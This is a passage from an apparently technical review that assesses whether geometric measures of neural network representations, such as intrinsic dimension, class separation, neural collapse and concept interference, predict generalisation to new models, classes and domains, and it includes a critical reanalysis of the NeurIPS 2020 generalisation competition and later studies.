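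The intrinsic dimension of each sequence came from BERT's token representations. A website's privacy policy had a dimension of 2.08, and a description of a lakeside town in Malawi had 9.07. The relation with memorisation depended on how many copies of a text were in the training data:

- **Fewer than 10 copies.** All four models memorised texts with high dimension less often.
- **Between 10 and 100 copies.** The pattern was weaker in the larger models and slightly reversed in the small ones.
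- **Between 100 and 1,000 copies.** Dimension made almost no difference.

The dimension is computed from BERT's representations of the text, so it does not measure the geometry of the model that memorised the text. Low dimension may also reflect stock phrases. Privacy policies exist in many slightly different versions, and Arnold counted only exact copies, so a model may have seen such a text far more often than Arnold's count. Arnold plots the results without reporting effect sizes, and does not test predictions on held-out texts.

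### Straighter paths through a sentence

In 2023, Eghbal Hosseini and Evelina Fedorenko proposed that language models learn to straighten the path formed by the representations of successive words, which would make the next word easier to predict. If a path is straight and its steps are equal, repeating the last step gives the next point. For example, the point after (0, 0) and (1, 2) is (2, 4).

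Hosseini and colleagues later tested the idea on Gemma-2-27B, a 2024 model with 27 billion parameters. They used 600 passages from LAMBADA, a dataset in which predicting the last word requires the wider context. Paths became straighter relative to the first layer through the early layers, were straightest in layers 15 to 25 and then became more curved towards the output. Paths straightened less for random text.

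They say this establishes straightening as a proxy for predictive processing. The random-text control shows that the effect depends on meaningful input. But random text differs from real text in many ways, so the control doesn't show that the model predicts better where the path is straighter. A more direct test would compare real passages of similar difficulty and check whether the model predicts better on those with straighter paths.

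*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) finds that the path of representations straightens mainly at the last word of a sentence, and that the largest jump between tokens comes just afterwards. Averaging over a whole passage hides this pattern.

*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) uses the path of a model's hidden states through a text to predict how much effort people need to process each word. Words that pushed the representation off its recent course were harder for people to process, even after accounting for how unexpected the words were. Yet at the layer that gave this result, the direction of one step was almost unrelated to the direction of the next. The paper concludes that the model does not use the path to process text. A geometric pattern can therefore help predict human behaviour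 even if the model does not use that pattern.

### A different meaning of "intrinsic dimensionality"

Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, report a stronger link between intrinsic dimensionality and performance on new tasks. They define intrinsic dimensionality as the smallest number of parameters one must train for a model to reach a given accuracy on a task. This quantity does not measure the shape of activations, and they state that it differs from the dimension of a data manifold.

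They varied the number of trainable parameters using LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix and trains a correction made from two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, the smallest possible correction has 2,000 parameters instead of a million. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters on school mathematics problems with solutions written in 14 styles. They then found the smallest correction that reached the same target for every style, which was 63 per cent training accuracy for the larger model. The table shows four of the styles for that model, with accuracy averaged over six test sets.

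| Style of solution | Parameters needed (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program, then executed | 1.49 | 46.2% |
| Free reasoning by a larger model | 2.05 | 42.0% |
| One or two sentences of reasoning | 3.92 | 32.6% |
| Answer only | 5,246 | 7.2% |

The last figure exceeds the size of the model because, at full width, the two correction matrices together have more entries than the original.

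Across all 14 styles, those that needed fewer parameters tended to have higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the larger model and 0.75 for the smaller. The best low-compute baseline was perplexity, which measures how unlikely the solutions are according to the original model, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.63. Five of the six test sets contained altered problems, such as ones with irrelevant sentences or larger numbers, so the forecasts also covered out-of-distribution data.

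Prasad and colleagues then tested two groups of puzzles, algorithmic and visual or pattern-based, including types that were not in the training data. They compared four styles of solution in each group, and the parameter count ranked all four correctly in both. A random ranking would be correct one time in 24 for each group. On the visual or pattern-based puzzles, giving the answer without any reasoning needed the fewest parameters and also worked best, so the measure does not simply favour longer solutions.

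The method takes up to 30 fine-tuning runs for each style. Someone who already has test problems could instead fine-tune the model once per style and measure its accuracy directly.

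## Measures tested on models and datasets hidden from their designers

Most of the correlations described so far come from networks that the researchers had already examined when they chose a measure. Research on the generalisation gap had the same weakness, and in 2019 and 2020 researchers in that field developed stricter tests. Most of the measures they tested describe a network's weights or outputs rather than the geometry of its representations, but the same tests work for geometric measures.

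### Forty measures and 10,000 networks

Researchers who proposed a new measure had usually tested it on only a few networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image classifiers. They varied seven hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), including depth, which is the number of layers, and learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Three values of each hyperparameter gave 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They trained every network until its loss on the training data reached about the same low value, because differences in loss could otherwise have predicted which networks would generalise better.

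Each measure was scored by checking, for pairs of networks, whether the network with the higher value also had the larger generalisation gap. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, is the share of pairs for which this is true minus the share for which it is false.

A measure can get a good τ even if it reflects nothing about a network except its depth. Deeper networks generalised better in this collection, so a measure that ranked networks by depth, and ordered those of equal depth at random, would have a τ of 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in only one hyperparameter, and averaged the results over all seven hyperparameters. The depth measure scores 0.11 on this average, because it is informative only when depth is the hyperparameter that varies.

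Some well-known measures failed badly. One multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. In theory, it should be higher for networks that generalise worse, but its τ was −0.54. The best measure was a form of sharpness, which is high if changes that are small relative to the weights make the network misclassify its training data. It had a τ of 0.48, and averaged 0.52 in comparisons that varied one hyperparameter at a time.

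### Averages that hide failures

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected to judging measures by their average performance in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). A measure might correctly predict the effect of depth on one dataset and predict the opposite of the true effect on another, yet still score well on average. They argued that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst prediction within the range of cases it is meant to cover.

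They trained ten networks with different random seeds for each of 1,000 hyperparameter combinations. Each comparison was between two combinations that differed in one setting, such as depth. A measure's error was the share of network pairs for which it put the gaps in the wrong order. They discarded comparisons in which the difference between the gaps could have been noise, which left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of layer width.

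All 24 measures had an error of 100 per cent in at least one comparison. This worst-case standard is very strict, since a measure that fails in one unusual case scores the same as one that fails in half of them. The results for individual hyperparameters are more informative. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training data, but none reliably predicted the effect of network depth across both datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). On SVHN alone, some predicted the effect of depth correctly every time.

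Dziugaite and colleagues also explain how a measure can predict error without affecting it. A support vector classifier chooses the smallest weights that separate the classes by a fixed score. Small weights therefore indicate widely separated classes, which usually means fewer errors on new data. But doubling all the weights after training changes no prediction, so their size does not itself cause errors. The participation ratio has the same weakness, since rescaling units changes it but not the network's output.

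### The 2020 competition

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rules for a contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Entrants wrote a program that took a trained network and its training data and returned a single number, which was supposed to be higher for networks with a larger generalisation gap. The program never had access to the test images.

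The organisers trained 550 image classifiers and divided them into eight tasks, each a collection of networks trained on the same images with different hyperparameters. Entrants could download the networks for two tasks. For two more, they could submit up to five programs a day and see the scores on a public leaderboard. The last four tasks stayed hidden. The organisers used only these four to choose the winner, and scored one submission per team.

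This was a demanding version of the new-model test because most of the hidden networks were trained on datasets that entrants had not worked with. But each network classified new images from the same source as its training data, so the results do not show whether a measure can predict performance on new classes. The competition also left out networks with skip connections, which let information bypass layers, so it did not cover ResNets or transformers.

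### How the score works

The organisers scored entries by conditional mutual information. This is the information that a measure gives about the generalisation gap beyond what the hyperparameters already reveal. The calculation has five steps:

1. For each pair of networks, record which has the higher value of the measure and which has the larger gap.
2. Choose a small set of hyperparameters and group the networks that share the same values. Two learning rates and two depths, for example, give four groups.
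3. Within each group, calculate the mutual information between the two comparisons, Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ]. Here *a* is the result of comparing the measure and *b* is the result of comparing the gap.
4. Average over the groups and divide by the entropy of *b*, which is the highest value the average could have. The result lies between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat for other sets of hyperparameters and keep the lowest result.

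The final score is the average over tasks, usually multiplied by 100. If each pair counts in both orders, and the measure orders a share *q* of the pairs correctly, the score for a single group is

100 × [1 + *q* log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)].

A measure scores 0 if it orders half the pairs correctly, 19 if it orders three quarters correctly and 53 if it orders nine tenths correctly. A score in the twenties can therefore mean the ranking is fairly good.

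Grouping the networks prevents depth from earning a high score. Among networks of equal depth, the depth measure predicts no better than chance, so it scores zero there, and its final score is also zero because only the lowest result counts. The VC dimension, a classical measure of a model's capacity, depends only on the network's design, and it scored 0.00 on both downloadable tasks.

Grouping cannot remove every confounder. In the 2019 study, which introduced the score, models in the same group shared the values of at most two hyperparameters, and Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the others could still affect both the measure and the gap. Grouping by all the hyperparameters would leave no differences within each group to explain.

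The score also doesn't depend on the direction of the relationship, so a measure that gets 90 per cent of pairs wrong scores as well as one that gets 90 per cent right. charlesmartin14 (2020) gave an example in *explain the baseline behavior*, a thread on the competition's forum. Training accuracy, which varied slightly because not every network reached 100 per cent, had an average score of 7.6 on the two downloadable tasks, compared with 5.5 for sharpness. Yet in nine subsets of these networks, sharpness had rank correlations of 0.39 to 0.82, while training accuracy had mostly negative ones.

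The participation ratio could score well on both image classifiers and language models, even though its correlation with accuracy had opposite signs in Yadav's surveys of the two. An engineer choosing a network would still need to know whether to prefer a high value or a low one.

The thread also includes an example of a measure failing on a new collection of networks. Sharpness scored about 10 on task 2 but only 0.5 on task 1. The lead organiser replied that the task 2 networks resembled those in the 2019 study, where sharpness had done very well, and that the task 1 networks had not existed at the time of that study.

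### A winning entry with a geometric component

Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the winning entry, which multiplies two numbers. The first, the Davies–Bouldin index, measures how well the representations of different classes separate. For classes *i* and *j*, it uses the ratio

(*S*ᵢ + *S*ⱼ) / *M*ᵢⱼ,

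where *S* is the typical distance of a class's points from their centre and *M* is the distance between the two centres. If both classes have a spread of 1 and their centres are 4 apart, the ratio is 0.5. If the centres are only 2 apart, it is 1. The standard index takes each class's highest ratio with any other class and averages these over the classes. Doubling every activation leaves it unchanged, which helps when comparing different networks.

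The second number is the network's error rate on blended images, which measures its behaviour. Natekar and Sharma make each blend by averaging two training images of the same class, pixel by pixel, and count an error when the network doesn't assign the blend to that class. A high product of the two numbers predicts a large generalisation gap.

| Task | Images | Access for entrants | Winning entry's score |
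|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | Download | 0.0 |
| 2 | House numbers (SVHN) | Download | 32.1 |
| 4 | CINIC-10, networks with batch normalisation | Leaderboard | 31.8 |
| 5 | CINIC-10, networks without it | Leaderboard | 15.9 |
| 6 | Flowers | Hidden | 44.0 |
| 7 | Pets | Hidden | 12.6 |
| 8 | Clothing | Hidden | 9.2 |
| 9 | CIFAR-10, trained with altered copies | Hidden | 25.9 |

There was no task 3. CINIC-10 is a larger collection of small photographs, and batch normalisation is a step that rescales activations during training.

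The winning entry averaged 19.9 on the first four tasks and 22.9 on the hidden tasks. Natekar and Sharma also report scores for two measures based on the margin around the class boundary. These averaged 31.6 and 30.1 on the first four tasks but 13.9 and 9.3 on the hidden tasks, where the winning entry did better than both.

The winning entry's lead depends heavily on the flowers task. On the other hidden tasks, the entry averages 15.9, compared with 14.7 for the better of the two margin measures. Four tasks are too few to reliably rank measures this close.

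Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, report that the errors on blended images alone scored an average of 16.8 on the four hidden tasks. Adding the geometric part raised the score on all four, by about six points on average. Class separation in the representations therefore helped to predict the gap in networks that the designers had never seen. This is evidence for a measure of spread relative to distance, much like the radius in the theory of manifold capacity, but not for intrinsic dimension or curvature.

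The index's score depended heavily on the layer used. Natekar and Sharma used the first layer, which they considered most suitable for comparing different designs. At that layer, the index by itself scored 1.8 on task 1 and 8.0 on task 2, compared with 25.2 and 22.2 at the third layer from the end. Reporting only the best layer could therefore have exaggerated how well the index works on unknown networks.

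### Later measures on the same networks

After the competition, the organisers released all the networks, and other researchers tried to improve on the winning score. Schiff and colleagues blended images in many proportions instead of only half and half. They plotted accuracy against the amount of blending and summarised the curve with a score modelled on the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. Testing many proportions can reveal that one network's accuracy drops much sooner than another's as blending increases, even when the two are equally accurate on half-and-half blends.

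Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, measured the input margin, which is how far a training image must change before the network classifies it differently. For almost any image a small change is enough, but it is often a change that never occurs in real photographs. They therefore allowed changes only along the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most. This raised the margin's average rank correlation with test accuracy from 0.24 to 0.66. Margins measured in hidden layers reached a correlation of 0.51 at best.

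| Measure | Average on tasks 1, 2, 4 and 5 | Average on tasks 6 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on half-and-half blends | 18.1 | 16.8 |
| Winning entry: class separation × errors on blends | 19.9 | 22.9 |
| Schiff and colleagues' best combination | 23.1 | 24.2 |
| Mouton and colleagues' restricted margins | 29.3 | 27.0 |

Of the two later scores, Mouton and colleagues' is the stronger evidence. Schiff and colleagues tried many versions of their measure on all eight tasks and highlighted the best, so their score is no longer a held-out result. Mouton and colleagues developed their measure without using tasks 6 to 9, although nothing external prevented them from using those tasks. Their measure still had weaknesses. It scored only 5.1 on task 5, and in task 1 the relation between margin and accuracy differed between networks with two and six convolutional layers.

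The measure with the highest hidden-task average in the table therefore uses distances between images, not the geometry of representations. Mouton and colleagues also mention a method that tests each network on artificial images from a generative model. Accuracy on these images predicts generalisation very well, but it does not show which property of the network is responsible.

### Fractal dimension and the path of the weights

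Another group of measures uses the fractal dimension of the path a network's weights take during training, rather than the shape of the cloud of points that represent different inputs to one trained network. Each point on the path is the full set of weights at one training step, in a space with one axis per weight. Fractal dimension measures how jagged the path is. A smooth curve has dimension one, while a very jagged path can have a higher dimension, because measuring it more finely keeps revealing extra length.

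Several researchers used fractal dimension to derive limits on the generalisation gap. One version, the persistent homology dimension, also appeared to correlate with the gap. Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues re-examined this correlation in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024) and found that differences in hyperparameters confounded it. The measure also failed to predict how well networks generalised after training from poor initial weights.

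Learning rate can confound the relationship between path dimension and generalisation gap. Suppose that networks trained with a high learning rate have a dimension of about 2 and a gap of about 5 percentage points, while those trained with a low learning rate have a dimension of about 3 and a gap of about 10 points. Dimension and gap will then correlate strongly across all the networks, even if they are unrelated among networks with the same learning rate.

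*Fractal Dimension Generalization Measure* (2020), an entry in that year's competition, uses fractal dimension to compare the complexity of the boundary between a network's classes with that of the data. It reports that the method was not competitive with the best entries and that its results varied widely.

Tan and colleagues' results are not direct evidence against the intrinsic dimension of representations as a predictor, but it could be confounded in the same way, for example by the regularisation strength that Brown and colleagues varied. Comparing networks with the same regularisation strength, as the competition's score can do, would test whether dimension predicts anything that regularisation strength does not.

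## Forecasting performance on new classes, domains and combinations

The 2020 competition tested measures on new models, but each model performed the task it had been trained on. Chou and colleagues tried to forecast performance on new tasks by measuring the geometry of a network's training classes, then checking how well its representations supported classes absent from its training. They first used small networks to find out which geometric markers were predictive, then applied two of those markers to published models.

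### The search for markers in small networks

They trained five kinds of image classifier, including ResNet, VGG and DenseNet, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They trained each kind 96 times, once for every combination of two optimisers (procedures for adjusting the weights), four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. The networks correctly classified more than 99 per cent of the training photographs and 88 to 95 per cent of the test photographs.

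They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on the classes of CIFAR-100, or on ImageNet photographs shrunk to the same size. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 could differ widely in the accuracy of these probes. To explain the differences, they computed three groups of markers from CIFAR-10 data alone:

- *Outputs:* test accuracy, and several measures of how confident the network's predictions are.
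- *Simple statistics of the last layer before the readout:* the sparsity of its activations, the correlations between units, and the typical distance and angle between representations.
- *Geometry of each class at that layer:* the participation ratio, the dimension *D* and utility Ψ from the theory of manifold capacity, a measure of neural collapse, and the numerical rank, which counts the directions with at least a thousandth of the variance of the largest one.

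Probes on new classes were more accurate in networks whose familiar classes had a higher participation ratio, *D* and Ψ. This held across network designs, optimisers and both sets of new classes, whether the measurements came from training or test photographs. Test accuracy and the simple statistics correlated weakly or inconsistently with probe accuracy. Numerical rank predicted probe accuracy well in most settings but failed in others, such as VGG-19 with one of the optimisers. *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry*, a 2025 forerunner of the paper, describes the same pattern for dimension.

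Chou and colleagues interpret low *D* and Ψ as a sign of overspecialisation. A network that recognises cows partly by the grass around them needs few features for its training classes, and those features may be useless for anything else. This explanation is plausible, but the networks also differ in weight decay and learning rate, either of which could compress the classes and separately lower the probes' accuracy. Comparing only networks with the same settings, as the competition did, would help, but only three networks of each design share all their settings.

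A higher *D* indicates better transfer only among networks with similar accuracy on their familiar classes, since untrained networks also have a high *D* but transfer badly.

### Twenty designs with two sets of weights

For the second stage, they took 20 ImageNet classifiers from PyTorch, a software library. PyTorch offers two sets of weights for each design, and an engineer would normally choose the second because it is always more accurate on ImageNet.

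They measured *D* and Ψ on ImageNet photographs and predicted that the set with higher values of both would do better on new classes. They made no prediction if either difference was within measurement error. They then trained linear probes on nine other collections: pets, flowers, food, wild species, places, cars, textures, aircraft and skin lesions.

In one version of RegNet, a family of convolutional networks, the newer weights raise ImageNet accuracy from 80.1 to 82.7 per cent but lower the markers *D*, from 10.5 to 8.8, and Ψ, from 0.929 to 0.899. As predicted, probes did better with the older weights on six of the nine collections. On aircraft, the probe scored 41.8 per cent with the older weights and 28.0 per cent with the newer ones.

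The markers gave a prediction for 14 designs. (The paper's text gives 15, but its table lists 14, which matches the total of 126 comparisons at nine per design.) They predicted that the older weights would do better in 13 designs and the newer weights in WideResNet. These predictions were right in 92 of the 126 comparisons, or 73 per cent. Choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right in 37 per cent, according to Chou and colleagues.

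This is the closest any study of dimension has come to passing both the new-model and new-task tests. The direction of the prediction came from small networks trained on ten classes, and the published models had different designs, training methods and tasks.

### How much the markers add

The markers nearly always favoured the older weights, so a fair baseline is to always choose the older weights without measuring anything. The published accuracies are enough to calculate how well this baseline would have done.

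| Rule | Correct out of 126 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Higher *D* and Ψ | 92 | 73% |
| Always the older weights | 85 | 67% |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy | 40 | 32% |

The last two rows do not add up to 126 because one comparison is a tie. The markers beat the simple rule of choosing the older weights by seven comparisons, all on WideResNet, where the markers were right eight times out of nine and the simple rule once. On the other 13 designs, the two rules give the same choices. The evidence that *D* and Ψ can identify newer weights that transfer better therefore comes from a single design.

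The published figure of 37 per cent matches 67 out of 180 comparisons rather than a share of these 126, so it apparently covers all 20 designs, including the six for which the markers gave no prediction. On the 126 comparisons, ImageNet accuracy did even worse, at 32 per cent.

That correction helps the case for the markers. If ImageNet accuracy was right 67 times in all and 40 times on the 14 designs, it was right 27 times out of 54 on the other six. The two sets of weights were therefore evenly matched on those six, where the markers gave no prediction, while the older weights were usually better where the markers favoured them. Always choosing the older weights would have been right about 62 per cent of the time across all 20 designs. Withholding a prediction on some designs may therefore be more useful than the table suggests, though six designs are too few to be sure.

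The 126 comparisons are far from independent, because each pair of weights appears nine times. For 12 of the 14 designs, the markers picked the set of weights that won on most collections, compared with 11 for always choosing the older weights. Eight of the designs are RegNets, whose newer weights probably owe much to the same changes in training. The markers were right in 81 per cent of comparisons for the RegNets and 63 per cent for the other six designs.

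The markers did worst on the two largest vision transformers. For ViT-L/16, *D* fell from 9.56 to 6.49, the largest drop in the table, yet the set with lower *D* did better on five of the nine collections. For ViT-H/14, the markers were right only once. "Older" and "newer" are misleading labels for these models, because their makers trained only the readout on ImageNet in the first set and adjusted the whole network in the second. Adjusting the whole network compressed the classes in both models but improved the probes on most new collections.

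The markers' success also varied with the new task. They were right for all 14 designs on food and 13 on flowers, but only seven on places and four on pets. ImageNet already contains more than a hundred dog breeds, so a task involving cat and dog breeds is hardly new to these networks. On pets, the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy performed better for 11 of the 14 designs.

Other geometric markers did about as well. Chou and colleagues tried the participation ratio, numerical rank, neural collapse and the average distance within a class, alone and in pairs, and their predictions were right 62 to 76 per cent of the time. Some combinations slightly beat *D* and Ψ. The experiment supports the broad idea that heavily compressed classes transfer worse, but it can't identify which geometric quantity matters. It also doesn't show that the theory behind *D* gives a better marker than the simpler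 participation ratio.

The choice of weights matters mainly when the network stays frozen. When the whole network was retrained on flowers or cars, both sets of starting weights led to similar accuracy, although networks starting from the older set sometimes learned faster at first.

### Familiar classes in corrupted photographs

The markers failed on corrupted images. Chou and colleagues tested their small networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, fog or pixelation, or with altered brightness. The classes were the same as in training, so the networks used their original readouts. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not fully reliable, and the link between compression and poor performance did not hold.

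This difference makes sense because a new probe may need the variation that compression removes, while the original readout does not. If a network maps all cats to nearly the same point, the original readout still works as long as images of cats in fog map there too. Anyone using the markers must therefore know in advance whether deployment will involve new classes or altered images of old ones.

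### Neural collapse and transfer

In 2020 Vardan Papyan and colleagues described an extreme form of compression, which they called neural collapse. Late in training, after a classifier has learned its training examples, its representations of each class shrink towards a single point.

Chou and colleagues review conflicting results on whether collapse harms transfer. Tomer Galanti and colleagues found in 2022 that collapse can extend to new classes, but only if the network is trained on many classes with many examples of each. Photographs of an unfamiliar animal, for example, then also form a tight cluster. Jiachen Zhu and colleagues found in 2023 that training networks to have diverse, uncorrelated features improved their performance on out-of-distribution data.

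The number of training classes may account for part of the conflict. Ten class centres span at most nine directions, so a fully collapsed network trained on CIFAR-10 describes each photograph with at most nine numbers. A thousand centres can span 999 directions, which are more likely to include whatever distinguishes a new class. Consistent with this, Sorscher and colleagues found that learning of new classes improved with the number of training classes.

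The usual measure of collapse compares variation within classes to variation between them:

NC1 = (1/*P*) tr(Σ_W Σ_B†).

Here *P* is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class centres and † denotes a pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only along directions where it is not zero. For example, if the centres of two classes differ along only one direction, with a variance of 4, and each class has a variance of 1 along it, NC1 is ½ × ¼ = 0.125. If the variance within classes shrinks to 0.04, NC1 falls to 0.005.

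NC1 uses a pseudo-inverse, so it ignores variation in any direction along which the class centres do not differ. In a layer of 512 units with ten classes, it ignores at least 503 directions. A network can therefore have an NC1 near zero and still have plenty of variation that a new probe could use. The participation ratio includes all directions, which may be why it predicted transfer more consistently in the small networks.

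Compression also tends to increase with depth, so an earlier layer may suit a new task better. Wojciech Masarczyk and colleagues found in 2023 that probes on a classifier's later layers often do worse on new data, and that the decline accompanies a fall in numerical rank. They called this the tunnel effect. *Layer by layer, module by module* examines vision transformers and concludes that probes get worse in deeper layers mainly because the new data differ from the training data. The comparisons of published weights used only the last layer before the readout. A network that ranked low in them might have done better with a probe on an earlier layer, so the markers may partly predict how much information the final layers discard.

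### Extending a readout to new orientations

Low dimension appears to help with another kind of novel task. *Generalizable Representation Geometry for Grating Stimuli in Primary Visual Cortex* (2025) analyses how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes. A decoder trained on a limited range of orientations could also decode orientations outside that range, and how well it did so correlated with both the dimension and the curvature of the manifold of responses. Ye (2026), in *Towards Understanding Robust Neural Coding Through Representational Geometry*, reports the direction of this relationship, with better decoding of held-out orientations when manifolds were lower-dimensional and straighter.

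Straightness should help a readout extrapolate. Suppose a researcher fits a readout near the start of a curve to estimate position along it from a weighted sum of activations. If the curve is straight, the readout stays correct along its whole length. If the curve is an arc of radius 1, a readout aligned with its starting direction gives sin *s* at distance *s*, which is 0.48 at a distance of 0.5 but only 1.00 at 1.5. On an arc of radius 10, the estimate at 1.5 is 1.49. Gratings look the same after a turn of 180°, so the responses to all orientations form a closed loop, which has to bend somewhere.

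Dimension has the opposite sign here from what Chou and colleagues found, probably because the readout is used differently. They trained a new probe on examples of the new classes, so it could learn to use any extra directions of variation. The orientation decoder is not trained on the held-out range. If the responses there extend in directions that hardly varied during training, the training data provide little information about how to weight those directions.

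Ye also examined PredNet, a neural network that learns to predict the next frame of a video. Training gave it low-dimensional, low-curvature representations and better generalisation to held-out orientations. This shows that such geometry and better generalisation can arise together, but training also changes many other properties of a network.

*Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* measured the turning angles of PredNet's representations over successive video frames. The angles changed little from layer to layer, both for street scenes like those in its training data and for other videos, so PredNet did little to straighten the paths of these videos. This is compatible with the previous result, which concerns the manifold of orientations, but evidence about one kind of straightening cannot replace evidence about the other.

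### Angles between concepts

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to predicting individual failures. They try to predict which combinations of familiar concepts a language model will get wrong, without showing it the combinations. For example, a model might correctly answer who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, but fail when asked for the birth year of the author of *1984*.

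Their explanation starts from superposition, in which a language model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features can't all have perpendicular directions. Two features at a small angle can interfere when both are active. In theory, a perfect decoder could still separate them if few features were active at once and there were no noise. Lu and colleagues assume that real models decode imperfectly and therefore fail more often on combinations of features with similar directions.

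They define the interference among a set *S* of feature directions *a*ᵢ as

CI = maxᵢ (1/|*S*|) Σ |cos(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)|, summed over all *j* ≠ *i*.

For two concepts, this is half the absolute cosine of the angle between their directions. Perpendicular directions give 0, an angle of 60° gives 0.25 and identical directions give 0.5.

For each two-step question, the researchers recorded the last token's representation at one middle layer for both component questions. They kept only cases where the model answered both component questions correctly, so any failure came from combining them. Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, still failed on 78 per cent of these two-step questions.

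Accuracy was lower on questions with higher interference. Lu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.855 between the two when they sorted the questions into bins, but only −0.21 for individual questions, which corresponds to about 4 per cent of the variation in correctness. Averaging within bins removes most of the scatter, so the binned correlation shows the overall trend but overstates how well interference predicts whether a particular answer is correct.

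Ranking the questions by interference can still help a developer find failures with fewer checks. A developer could start with the highest interference and, at each failure, record the share of questions checked so far that were failures. These shares average about 0.87, compared with 0.78 when the questions are in random order. The figures are 0.84 and 0.79 for OLMo-7B, and 0.70 and 0.60 for Qwen2.5-14B.

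The method also worked across languages. The two concepts were a fact, taken from an English prompt such as "the capital of Spain is", and a language, represented by the main directions of variation in ordinary text. In Llama-3.2-3B, interference ranked failures better than chance in all ten languages tested. In two other models it did so in 19 of 20 cases, and 18 of those results were statistically significant. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. That model's training data include a lot of Chinese, so it may retrieve some facts directly in Chinese instead of combining an English-centred fact with a language.

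These forecasts are about specific inputs and use a quantity that follows from a stated theory, much as Lee and colleagues recommend. They still depend partly on test data, because Lu and colleagues used a tenth of the data to select the layer. Lu and colleagues also had to subtract the average representation of each type of question. Without this step, the correlation for individual questions was +0.18, the opposite sign from the forecast, because question types differed in both their range of interference and their difficulty, which hid the trend within each type.

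Forecasts for whole categories of question were less reliable. Interference between categories correlated with average accuracy at −0.61 in Llama-3.2-3B, but more weakly and not significantly in the other two models.

Lu and colleagues ran the best-controlled tests on small transformers trained on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice". All the training data are known, so they could compare interference with how often concepts occurred, alone and together, as predictors of correctness. Interference had the strongest correlation with correctness in 11 of 13 settings. The trend also generally persisted among commands with the same number of concepts.

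Another control tested whether the forecast depends on the individual model, using 75 similarly accurate networks trained on the same data from different random seeds. Each network's failures were forecast from its own angles and from those of the other 74. On average, a network's own angles gave a better forecast than about 56 per cent of the other networks' angles, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant but small. Much of the signal is therefore common to networks with the same training data, and a developer could get almost as good a forecast from another network trained on that data.

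For the language models, the only baseline was a random order. A stronger baseline would be the model's confidence in its two separate answers, which can also be measured without combined questions. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the angles add anything to what a developer could learn from the outputs.

### Forecasts from circuits

Some researchers study circuits instead of geometry, which they argue is the wrong thing to measure. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a particular computation in a network. They identify one by estimating how much the output would change if they disabled each connection.

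*Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives two measures from the circuits of vision transformers, neither of which needs labels for the new data. The first ranks models before deployment, and the second tracks how much a single model's circuit changes when its inputs change. On average, their correlations with performance were 13.4 and 34.1 per cent better, respectively, than those of existing label-free measures.

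The first measure has a much smaller lead over ordinary accuracy on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. The models were trained on one style and tested on another, which gives 12 tasks. *Inside-Out* reports in its supplementary results that the best-performing version of the circuit measure had an average rank correlation of 0.90 with accuracy in the new style. The average was 0.88 for accuracy in the original style, which is much easier to compute.

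RankMe, the measure of effective rank that Mordacq and colleagues used for comparison, did much worse. Its correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.82 and were negative in all three tasks where the new style was sketches. As with the corrupted photographs, the classes stayed the same, and ordinary accuracy predicted performance better than a geometric measure did.

*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compares a network's circuits for each class across styles. Its score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. Across 48 models on PACS, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on styles left out of training. Three standard measures of similarity between activations had correlations of 0.58, 0.23 and 0.14.

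They also argue that measures of activations cannot succeed in general, because two networks may produce the same activations on familiar data through different computations and then behave differently on new data. This argument applies equally to *D* and Ψ. It rules out any guarantee that such markers will work, but not a useful correlation among the networks people train in practice. Similarly, Braun and colleagues' elephant-shaped representations do not show that ordinary training produces such representations.

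Banerjee and colleagues also offer a guarantee that their ranking approaches the true one as the number of sampled styles or other domains grows. But the proof assumes that the score, averaged over all domains, already ranks the models by accuracy, so it shows only that a large enough sample gives a good estimate of that average. The assumption is based on the observed correlations, so the case for circuits is also empirical. Although Banerjee and colleagues describe the method as using only a model's weights, finding the circuits to compare requires images from several domains.

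## Experiments that change the geometry

The forecasts for new classes and combinations rest on correlations. To find out whether geometry affects performance, researchers have to change the geometry and see whether performance changes too. They can do this indirectly, by training networks in different ways, or directly, by overwriting the activations of a trained network while it runs.

### Seven tasks on one map

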